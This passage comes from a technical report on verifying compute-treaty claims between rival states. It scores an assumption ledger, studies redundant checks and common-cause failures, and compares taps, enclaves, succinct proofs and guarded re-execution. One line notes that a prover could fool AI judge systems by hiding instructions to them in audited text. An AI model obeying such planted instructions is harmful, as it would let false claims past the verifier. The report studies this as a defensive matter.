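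| 9 | Nobody could know the random challenge before the record froze | Mathematical and institutional | Verifier | Soundness | The prover can cheat only where the audit won't look |
| 10 | Nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash | Mathematical | Verifier | Soundness | The prover can swap data after committing to them |
| 11 | No training that the treaty covers used unmonitored chips or cables | Physical | Verifier | Soundness | The audit misses the extra training |
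| 12 | The proof counts every operation that the treaty counts | Definition | Verifier | Soundness | A correct proof supports a false claim |
| 13 | Guards, inspectors and administrators follow the agreed procedures | Institutional | Both | Soundness and confidentiality | Someone can bypass the sensors or carry out secrets |
| 14 | The proofs and hashes reveal nothing beyond the agreed facts | Mathematical and software | Prover | Confidentiality | The verifier learns about the model or data |
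| 15 | The prover's stored data survive, and chip errors stay within the agreed tolerance | Physical | Prover | Acceptance of honest claims | The verifier rejects an honest claim |

The second table contains the remaining columns. The review dates are invented.

| Row | Evidence | Would anyone notice a failure? | Replacement | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factory inspections, though a scan can miss a hidden change | Probably not | A card from another maker | March 2027 |
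| 2 | Tests on sample cards; attacks on server processors count against it | Probably not | A tap that the verifier owns | January 2027 |
| 3 | Trials with cards that the policy should reject | Only through such trials | A corrected policy | Before each run |
| 4 | Code audits and automated tests | Rarely | Corrected software, and a new check of old records | At every update |
| 5 | Published mathematical proofs | Only if someone publishes the attack | More checks in each proof | March 2027 |
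| 6 | The warning about BN254 counts against it | Only if someone publishes the attack | Checking the inner proof directly | Now |
| 7 | Saved copies of the log that agree | Yes, if readers compare copies | A new operator and key | Monthly |
| 8 | Checks on who controls each witness | Yes, if readers compare copies | New witnesses | Monthly |
| 9 | The beacon's member list and the witnesses' timestamps | Probably not | A secret seed that the verifier commits to | Before each draw |
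| 10 | Years of public analysis without a practical attack | Only if someone publishes the attack | Another hash function | June 2027 |
| 11 | Chip counts, cameras and satellite images | Only if an inspector or informant finds out | More inspections | Monthly |
| 12 | A comparison of the treaty with the audit program, which shows gaps | Yes, by reading both carefully | A narrower treaty or a broader proof | Now |
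| 13 | Drills and camera footage | Sometimes | Mixed teams that watch one another | Monthly |
| 14 | A security analysis that covers one audit at a time | Probably not | None for secrets already lost | March 2027 |
| 15 | Trial recoveries of stored data and measured error rates | Yes | Extra copies and repeated computations | Monthly |

A full ledger would split several of these rows. Row 4, for example, covers a compiler, many circuits and a checker, and each has its own versions and history of bugs. This ledger has no row for the assumption that the verifier will discover a stolen card key in time to reject the card, because a theft may leave no trace.

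### Which rows can fail alone?

Before anyone scores the ledger, the verifier should treat row 6 as false because of the Ethereum Foundation's warning. Row 12 is also false if the treaty covers all the computation behind a model, because the proof counts only the computation in the declared run.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains why such problems come first. In the method it uses, an unresolved doubt about one claim leaves every claim that depends on it unsupported, and probabilities for those claims are meaningless until someone resolves the doubt.

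Suppose that the two states fix both problems. They check the inner proof directly, which removes row 6, and they narrow the treaty to the main training run, which makes row 12 plausible. The cut sets for accepting a false claim are then:

- rows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, each by itself;
- rows 7 and 8 together.

The stack therefore has ten single points of failure, and only the log has a backup. Confidentiality can fail if any one of the assumptions in rows 1, 13 and 14 is false. Row 15 alone can make an honest claim fail.

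### Scoring the ledger

The chances in this table are invented to show the method. Each is the chance that a group of rows fails badly enough to let a false claim through. The last column shows what the total would be if that group could not fail, assuming the groups are independent.

| Group | Rows | Invented chance of failure | Total without this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–3 | 10% | 8.8% |
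| Site and rule | 11–13 | 5% | 13.6% |
| Proof system | 4–5 | 2% | 16.3% |
| Log | 7–8 | 1% | 17.1% |
| Random challenge | 9 | 1% | 17.1% |
| Shared hash function | 10 | 0.1% | 17.9% |

The bounds on the total are 10 percent, the largest single chance, and 19.1 percent, the sum. If the groups are independent, the total is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999) = 18.0 percent

The 18 percent is the chance that a usable weakness exists, not the share of accepted claims that are false. It leaves out the residual error.

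The hash function has its own row because several layers share it. Elliptic curves could also have their own row, since rows 2, 7, 8 and 9 all depend on them. If the other figures excluded a general attack on these curves and the verifier gave that attack a separate 2 percent chance, the sum would rise to 21.1 percent and the independent total to 19.6 percent.

The last column of the table is a guide to what to fix first, but the effort each fix takes also matters. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking doubts by how much they affect the total, how likely they are to prove justified and how much effort it would take to settle them.

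They also applied the same two formulas to part of a safety case, an argument that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. To be 95 percent confident in this claim, the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each of seven components. In the running example, 95 percent confidence would require each of the six groups to have about a 0.8 percent chance of failure, if all six were equal, and only the hash function meets that standard.

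### Are the numbers false precision?

The total of 18.0 percent comes from six guesses, not from measurement. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reported little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a technique usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing it with controlled experiments or historical cases. The same criticism applies to the scoring above.

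Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby write that different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. But they also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

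Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended the sum and product formulas used here, but no longer recommend them for general use. Both formulas give low confidence for any long argument and largely ignore how its parts support one another. This is less of a problem for the six groups, because a failure in any one of them is enough to make the verification fail. Still, a thorough ledger can look worse than a careless one because it has more rows. If an analyst splits a row in two, the two new chances should combine to match the old one, unless the analyst has found a new risk.

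Barrett and colleagues tried to make estimates more consistent by using language models instead of a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

A single figure also can't show whether experts have tested a card thoroughly or nobody has looked at it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) instead gives each claim three values, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For the hardware, a verifier might choose 70 percent belief, 3 percent disbelief and 27 percent uncertainty. The chance of failure would then lie between 3 percent, the disbelief alone, and 30 percent, the disbelief plus the uncertainty.

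Defenders of scoring can reply that the exact figures matter less than the ranking and the bounds, which survive large errors. Varying the hardware figure across this range tests the reply:

| Chance of hardware failure | Lower bound | Total if independent | Upper bound | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 11.6% | 12.1% | Site and rule |
| 5% | 5% | 13.4% | 14.1% | Hardware and site tied |
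| 10% | 10% | 18.0% | 19.1% | Hardware |
| 30% | 30% | 36.2% | 39.1% | Hardware |

The reply is only partly right. The method for calculating the bounds works for any figures, but the bounds change a lot, and the total roughly triples. A verifier should therefore report a range instead of 18.0 percent. The ranking changes less, since hardware is always first or second, but it drops to second below 5 percent.

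The other five figures are guesses too. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the order of two risks is certain only when one is more than nine times the other. Hardware would still rank above the log, the random challenge and the hash function, but it might not rank above the proof system, even though hardware's figure is five times as large. The sum could be anywhere from 6 to 57 percent.

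Some rankings are much more robust. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, compares three ways to govern a network that relies on a proof system. In stage 0, four of seven council members can overrule the proofs. In stage 1, overruling them takes six of eight members. In stage 2, the simplified model gives the council no power at all. Each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt or unavailable. If p is the chance that the proof system fails, the chances that the network fails are:

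- stage 0: 0.27 percent
- stage 1: 3.8 percent of p, plus 0.002 percent
- stage 2: p

Stage 1 is the safest choice when p is between about 0.0024% and 7.1%, so an analyst could be wrong about p by a factor of a thousand and still choose correctly.

But Buterin warns that council members are not really independent, since they could collude or fall victim to the same attack. If there is a 1 percent chance of one event compromising the entire council, stage 1 is the safest only when p is between about 1 and 7.1 percent, and stage 2 is safer when p is lower. Varying p alone would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in the formula, which assumed independence.

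## When does a second check remove an assumption?

Buterin's council members protect a network only if they don't all fail at once. Likewise, a second check in a verification stack helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Even a fully independent check can make verification less reliable if the states combine the two results wrongly.

### Two acceptance rules

Suppose that a second network card, from a different maker, hashes the same traffic as the first. Let A mean that the prover can fool the first card, and B that it can fool the second. The states could agree on either of two rules:

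- Both cards must pass. A false claim gets through only if A·B is true, so the prover must fool both. But either card can block an honest claim by breaking down.
- One passing card is enough. A false claim gets through if A + B is true, so each card is a single point of failure. An honest claim fails only if both cards break down.

The table uses invented figures. Each card has a 10 percent chance of passing a false claim, a 5 percent chance of rejecting an honest one and a 3 percent chance of leaking secrets, all independent:

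| Rule | False claim passes | Honest claim fails | Secrets leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card only | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Two cards, both must pass | 1% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Two cards, one is enough | 19% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Three cards, two must pass | 2.8% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

An exception for broken equipment can make a strict rule lax. If the treaty lets the prover rely on one card whenever the other is out of order, the prover can disable whichever card it can't fool.

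Requiring agreement works best when there is a safe way to handle disagreement. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A treaty has no similarly safe response, because blocking an honest claim can itself cause a crisis.

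Neither rule protects the prover's secrets, since a card can leak what it sees before anyone decides whether to accept the claim. A second check can therefore improve soundness but weaken confidentiality. The verifier can avoid this by duplicating a part of the stack that never sees the secrets. For example, it could check the same zero-knowledge proof with two different programs and require both to accept.

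### Combining two cryptographic schemes

Cryptographers have studied this kind of duplication. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a (k, n)-robust combiner as a construction that combines n candidate schemes for a task into one that is secure if at least k of the candidates are. A (1, 2) combiner remains secure if only one of its two candidates fails.

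Digital signatures have a simple combiner. Suppose the log's operator and witnesses each sign every root twice, once with Ed25519, which uses an elliptic curve, and once with a scheme built from hash functions. The verifier accepts a root only if both signatures are valid.

To see why this works, imagine an attacker who can forge such pairs. Someone who wanted to break Ed25519 alone could put this attacker to work:

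1. Create a new key for the hash-based scheme.
2. Whenever the attacker asks for a signed message, get the Ed25519 signature from its real owner and add a hash-based signature made with the new key.
3. Wait for the attacker to forge a pair on a new message.
4. Keep the Ed25519 half, which is a forgery of Ed25519.

The same argument works with the two schemes swapped, so forging a pair is about as hard as breaking the stronger scheme, even if nobody knows in advance which one that is.

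This changes the formula for the log. With elliptic-curve signatures alone, it was H + Q + (O + K)·W, where Q was a general method for breaking elliptic curves. If D means that someone can break the hash-based scheme, Q becomes Q·D. Suppose that the scheme uses the same hash function as the log, so that breaking it would also break that function. Then D can't happen without H, and the formula becomes:

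log = H + Q·D + (O + K)·W = H + (O + K)·W

Trusting the log no longer requires assuming that elliptic curves are secure. The risk of theft, K, remains because a thief who breaks into the operator's computer can probably take both keys.

Other tools, such as commitments, are harder to combine. Publishing a file's hash under two different hash functions keeps the commitment binding if either function is sound. But the file's contents stay hidden only if neither hash reveals anything about them, so this method gives the verifier more protection and the prover less. Harnik and colleagues knew of only one way to combine commitments that protects both properties, and they call it highly inefficient.

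Researchers found a stronger obstacle for oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party offers two messages and another receives one of them. The sender must not learn which message the receiver chose, and the receiver must learn nothing about the other one. They proved that no combiner of a common type exists for two candidates. Combiners of this type treat each candidate as a sealed unit and send the other party every message it generates. For three candidates, of which two are secure, they built an efficient combiner.

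Their result has an exception that is useful for a treaty. Combining is simple if one party's protection is perfect and doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof can hide the prover's data this way, and a verifier can then demand two different proofs without weakening confidentiality.

A combiner can also protect against some attacks and not others. *Folklore, practice and theory of robust combiners* shows that the old practice of encrypting a message twice with different schemes resists several standard attacks if either scheme does. But double encryption doesn't guarantee protection when the attacker can keep requesting decryptions of other messages after seeing the target.

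Demanding two proofs is very different from wrapping one proof in another. A wrapped proof fails if either part fails. If the verifier instead requires separate proofs from RISC Zero and SP1, the prover has to forge both:

two proofs = P + r·s

Here r and s are failures specific to each system, and P is a mistake in something they share, such as the public audit program, so the second proof does not protect against P.

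### Programs that fail together

Two proof checkers written by different teams seem to offer similar protection. If each has a 2 percent chance of a serious bug and the bugs are unrelated, the chance that both have one is 0.04 percent.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of that condition. They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

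Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too.

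About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. Others overlooked one possible arrangement of the points when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The researchers did not think the specification caused these faults. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

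Supporters of writing several versions of a program objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these supporters had described it inaccurately. The original conclusion, which covers one small program, is that several versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. It doesn't imply that writing several versions is useless.

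Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents had calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

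Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two members shared. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their makers have since replaced, so newer agents may make fewer mistakes, though not necessarily more varied ones.

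Both experiments used random inputs, which understates the danger in a treaty, where a prover chooses what to submit and needs only one input that fools both checkers, however rare. The students' results give a rough estimate of how often such an input exists. Of the 162 possible pairs of one Virginia and one California program, 36 failed together at least once in a million inputs. The two programs' wrong answers may not always have matched, so comparing the outputs could have caught some of these failures.

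The same pattern has already appeared in proof systems, where three zkVMs independently failed to protect the same register. Testing can't rule out further shared bugs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify the independence assumption when the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input once in 10 billion. Confirming that rate would take tens of billions of tests.

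### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers assume from the start that some failures will coincide. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that coinciding failures need both a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever allows one cause to reach several components. For the two network cards, the cause might be a bug in a code library, and the coupling factor would be that both makers use the library.

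The beta-factor model reduces this to one number. Let Q be the chance that one check fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both checks. Then:

- the chance of a shared failure is βQ;
- the chance that one check fails for its own reasons is (1 − β)Q;
- the chance that both checks fail is about βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If each hardware check fails 10 percent of the time and a fifth of the failures share a cause, the result is:

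0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 2.6 percent

Independence would give 1 percent. The next table shows other values of β and the effect of a third check:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two checks both fail | Three checks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Because of the common cause, extra checks cannot reduce the chance of failure below 2 percent when β is 20 percent, so removing a shared library is more useful than buying a third card.

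In the scored ledger, the hardware had a 10 percent chance of failure and the total was 18.0 percent. If a second check covered all the hardware risks, the total would fall to 9.8 percent with full independence, or to 11.3 percent with β at 20 percent, so most of the benefit would remain even with a moderate overlap.

β is hard to choose. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, engineers can estimate it by answering a checklist about how a system is designed, built and operated. Such a checklist is meant for accidental failures. A hostile prover would search for a weakness that both checks share, so a treaty verifier should assume a higher β than an engineer would for the same equipment.

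The model also assumes that a common cause makes every check fail. In the alternative binomial failure rate model, a shared shock disables each check only with some probability, so a third or fourth check helps more. That model may suit a power surge, but a bug in shared code is likely to affect every copy.

### Cross-checking without shared chips

Cankaya builds an entire verification system around duplicate checks, so that rival states don't need a chip they both trust. In outline, it works as follows:

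1. The verifier's tap hashes network traffic and sends the hashes out as light through an optical fibre. A splitter gives the prover an identical copy. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else left the building.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes to audit. The prover loads the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
3. At least three computers in the room receive the same data. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the rules.
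4. The computers compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. The prover's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light. It can also delay the signal to hide its timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's computer, which confirms that the prover changed nothing.

Let V, P and T mean that the computers of the verifier, the prover and the third party fail to stop something improper. The verifier should assume that the prover's computer will approve any false claim, and the prover should assume that the verifier's computer will try to send out secrets. The two formulas are then:

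false claim passes = V·T

secrets leave in the result = P·T

Comparing results before release protects both sides. Each state is safe as long as its own computer works, even if the third party is dishonest. An ordinary second device improves soundness but weakens confidentiality.

This reduces availability, since any of the three computers can block a result. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of malfunctioning during an audit, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. A disagreement also triggers an investigation.

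A blocked result can carry information. The verifier's computer could send one bit per audit through deliberate faults, with a fault meaning 1 and a normal result meaning 0. Sending a 256-bit encryption key this way would take 256 audits and about 128 faults. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they would become suspicious.

The design removes several assumptions:

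- Neither state has to trust the other's chip makers or a jointly designed processor.
- The verifier doesn't have to rely on a signing key surviving inside a device that the prover controls.
- Neither state needs a trustworthy AI chip. A small trusted device can give the inputs to a fast, untrusted chip and withhold the answer that the prover claimed. The chip then can't simply copy that answer.

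It also adds some:

- Each state can make or obtain a simple device that the other has not compromised.
- The three computers don't share a serious flaw.
- The splitters and one-way links contain nothing hidden. This is the only equipment that both sides must inspect, and the simplest splitter is just two glass fibres fused together.
- Repeating a computation gives identical bits, which requires a record of details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together.
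- Guards and sensors prevent anyone from changing the equipment or sending signals out of the room. Even a few leaked bits could matter there, although the room might hold only three racks of computers.

The second of these deserves the most doubt. Cankaya acknowledges that the security of the comparison depends on it and recommends independently sourced parts with little shared code. That may be hard to achieve. One earlier design that the paper cites also relied on varied processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip. The results of Knight and Leveson suggest that even separately written code will share some mistakes. If all three computers run the same audit program and S is a bug in it, the formula becomes:

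false claim passes = S + V·T

The comparison would then protect against sabotaged hardware but not against S, much as Taiko's two enclave proofs could not protect against mistakes that affected both.

### Layers that are alternatives

Baker and colleagues also recommend several layers, but theirs combine differently from the card, log and proof. Their six layers are security features inside AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer would have to establish four things:

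1. The prover used its declared chips as it claimed.
2. Those uses followed the rules.
3. The prover made no undeclared use of known data centres.
4. It has no hidden data centres.

Since each layer would cover all four, a prover escapes only if every layer misses the cheating. In a stack like the running example, a false claim gets through if any necessary layer fails. The same word therefore has opposite effects on the tally. If every layer has a 10 percent chance of failing, the results are:

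| How the layers combine | Six layers | Seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary | 47% | 52% |
| Each is an alternative, and all are independent | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| Each is an alternative, with β at 20% | 2% | 2% |

A government can't decide whether to be reassured just from hearing that a system has "six layers." The ledger should record, for each layer, whether the claim depends on it or whether it is only a backup.

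Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some share assumptions. The network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on somebody being willing to talk, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. The layers can also raise false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 percent.

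Inside each layer, all four goals are necessary, as in a stack. Baker and colleagues assume that a prover will attack whichever goal gives it the best chance of escaping, so the layer is only as strong as its weakest goal. If each goal has a 10 percent chance of a usable gap, a prover that must choose a goal without knowing where the gaps are has a 10 percent chance of success. But a prover that can find the gaps before it cheats needs only one, and there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the four goals has one. Cankaya's prover, which practises on a replica, is closer to the second case.

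The running example is only part of one of these six layers, the network tap, and mainly serves the first goal. A whistleblower programme could be a real second check on it. Let W mean that the programme misses the cheating. The simplified formula for the card, log and proof was K + H + V + O·M, and it becomes:

F = (K + H + V + O·M)·W

With the programme in place, a single failure in the stack no longer lets cheating go undetected unless the programme misses it too. If the stack has an 18 percent chance of failure and the programme misses half of all cheating, the chance that both fail is 9 percent, assuming independence. But extracting a card's key might take only a few engineers, and a state would choose them for their loyalty. The programme would then be most likely to miss the same cheating that the stack misses, and the chance that both fail would stay close to 18 percent.

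## What does it cost to exchange one assumption for another?

A whistleblower programme can catch cheating that the stack misses, but the stack still depends on all its assumptions. A verifier that doubts one of them can instead replace the tool that needs it. The new tool has assumptions of its own, and it may cost more, take years to build, reveal more or cover less. The main exchanges for the running example are:

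| Exchange | No longer assumed | Newly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Attested network card → tap that the verifier owns | The card's maker is honest | Nobody tampers with the tap, and it doesn't leak the prover's data |
| Enclave → succinct proof | The chip's maker, keys and memory protection are sound | The circuits, the checker and the mathematics are sound |
| Succinct proof → re-execution on guarded machines | The circuits and the proof's mathematics are sound | The computers don't share a flaw, and nothing leaks from the room |
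| Public beacon → the verifier's own random number | The beacon's members don't collude, and the timestamps are right | The verifier keeps its number secret |
| Public log → roots handed to the other state | The log's operator or enough witnesses are honest | The roots reach the verifier |

### The network card and the tap

If the verifier builds the tap at home, a dishonest card maker can no longer help the prover. Instead of relying on a card's signatures, the verifier then relies on knowing where the tap came from and who has handled it since.

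Because the tap sits in the prover's building, the prover could open it or feed it invented traffic, so the verifier needs guards and sensors around it. The exchange moves much of the risk from the hardware to the site. The prover also takes on a new risk, because a device built by its rival now reads its traffic. An enclave inside the tap could protect the key that hides this traffic from the verifier. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that this brings back assumptions about attestation, leaks and the chip's maker.

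The tap must also hash traffic much faster than NVIDIA's current network card, which hashes about 10 gigabytes per second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the tap to hash more than 100 gigabytes per second, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. They list a Marvell chip at 12 to 25 gigabytes per second and expect about 40 from NVIDIA's next card.

Tapping a network is routine in other industries. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. To keep costs down, Cankaya would tap only the links between a group of servers and the outside, where traffic is much lighter. This works well for groups of a few hundred chips that answer users' requests. A training run may need a group as large as the whole cluster, and a tap at its edge would miss the server-to-server traffic that the proof in the running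 example relies on.

### Enclaves and succinct proofs

The prover could train inside enclaves on its AI chips and use their attestations as evidence that the arithmetic was correct. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) class enclaves and succinct proofs together as "trusted computers" because both can show that a program produced a given output. Enclaves are fast, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that they tie the verifier to particular chips and to the chips' maker.

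With a proof, the verifier no longer has to trust the chip or its maker to do the arithmetic correctly, but it still needs a card or a tap to show that the run took place.

Proofs cost far more computation. All but the last of these figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and the last is an estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues:

| What the proof covers | Model size (weights) | Proving time |
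|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one chip |
| Selected operations in an audit of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one chip |
| One step of light fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds on one chip |
| Generating text | 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens on one chip |
| One full step of the main training run | 405 billion | 7 hours on 1,024 chips |

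The systems use different hardware and security settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Memory is also a limit. Proving one light fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

Proving only a random sample of requests takes much less computing than proving them all. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that serve a model with 13 billion weights. Another 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many proving chips, if the computing needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has for smaller models.

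The saving can reduce coverage. At its default settings, Song's system accepts a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong. This may be enough for a customer who suspects that a company has substituted a cheaper model, but a treaty verifier would want a stricter limit. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work.

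For a training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest many small checks and a few large ones:

| Check | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| One full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.3 percent of a $100 million training budget. The authors have not yet measured how many equations each multiplication needs, and that number alone could change the costs by up to a factor of two.

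The 4,600 full-step checks needed to catch cheating in 0.1 percent of steps would cost about $64 million, while the same number of single-operation checks would cost about $55,000. But the single-operation checks work as well as the full-step checks only if every operation in a bad step is false. If the prover changed only one of the model's 126 layers, a single-operation check of a bad step would have about a 1 in 126 chance of finding the change.

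### Succinct proofs and re-execution

The third exchange gives up some secrecy to avoid the computation that proofs require. In Cankaya's guarded room, each state's computer repeats the selected work and compares the result. Three computers repeating a step do about three times the work of that step, whereas proving a step of light fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Re-execution could be slower than this suggests if a computer has to imitate another chip's rounding in software.

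The room can also check reinforcement learning and models that activate only some of their weights, which the proof design leaves out, because a computer can repeat any work that the prover has recorded in enough detail. It could even run AI systems that read the outputs and judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose. The verifier would then have to assume that the prover can't fool these systems, for example by hiding instructions to them in the text.

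In exchange, the prover accepts a greater risk of leaks, because the verifier's own computer handles the weights and data in the guarded room. With a proof, no device controlled by the verifier handles them. A separate room at each data centre keeps them on site but creates more places where they could leak. One shared room is easier to guard, but the prover has to send its secrets there.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Cankaya applies the same idea, preferring re-execution for now and proofs if they mature. The choice need not be permanent, because if the prover keeps the committed data, the states could later use a proof to check a run they first audited by re-execution.

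### Replacing the beacon and the log

Two states can avoid the public beacon by using the verifier's committed seed instead. They can avoid the public log if the prover, or the tap, sends every root straight to the verifier. The formula for the audit was:

audit = H + (O + K)·W + P + S + T

With both exchanges, it becomes:

audit = H + G

H is still a broken hash function, and G means the prover learns the seed early. The operator, the witnesses, the beacon's members and the timestamps no longer appear. A missing root could make an honest claim fail, but it would not let a false claim through, because the verifier would notice the gap.

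Both exchanges add little overhead. For a model with 126 layers, six roots per layer at 32 bytes each come to about 24 kilobytes per step, or 24 gigabytes for a million steps. Secrecy improves slightly, because outsiders no longer see how many layers the model has.

The verifier must guard the seed for months and then reveal it. In the version that audits short windows, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat an unrevealed seed as a rejection or a breach, never as a reason for a new draw. The states would need to agree beforehand on who is at fault when a seed isn't revealed, or a hostile verifier could block an honest claim by withholding it.

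The larger cost falls on other states. A third state that might join in a penalty, or that fears the two are covering for each other, can check very little:

- **The seed.** It can confirm that the seed matches the commitment. It can't tell whether the verifier passed the seed to the prover before the record froze.
- **The roots.** If the two states show it different copies, it can't tell who changed theirs. If the copies agree, the two states may have rewritten the record together.

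Neither problem affects the verifier, which knows what it did with its own seed and copy. With a beacon and a witnessed log, the third state doesn't have to trust either side's account.

Signed receipts would solve part of the problem. If the prover signs each root and the verifier signs for it, neither can later change its copy alone. The states could also hash the seed together with a beacon value published after the freeze. The prover would then have to defeat both:

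draw = G·(P + S + T)

A third state that can't rule out G is no worse off than with the beacon alone, but a failure of either source can delay the audit. A public record is also harder to suppress than two private copies, which could both vanish if the agreement collapsed. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains aim to stay available even if some of their operators are hostile.

### How soon could each option be ready?

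Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use timing as an argument for proofs. They estimate about 36 months for a proof of concept, against six to ten years for special verification chips. Published estimates for the main options cover different stages:

| Option | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and guarded rooms from existing parts | Weeks or months | Cankaya's target for deployment |
| Tamper-evident enclosures added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Development to a deployable design |
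| Succinct proofs of training | About 3 years | A deployable proof of concept |
| Verification hardware built into new AI chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Design until older chips no longer matter at the frontier |
| Special verification chips | 6–10 years | Specification to installation across a cluster |

The gap between 36 months and six to ten years is smaller than it looks, because the 36 months lead to a proof of concept that still has to be put into service. That period starts in June 2026 and depends on coordinated progress on open problems, including the proof of backpropagation.

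Cankaya wants to use parts that manufacturers already sell, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. But "weeks or months" is a requirement for the design, and some pieces don't exist yet. For example, nobody has built the filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic in the simple, fixed hardware that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. Even so, these gaps look more like ordinary engineering problems than the gaps in the proof design do, so Cankaya's approach is the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon.

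### The case for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

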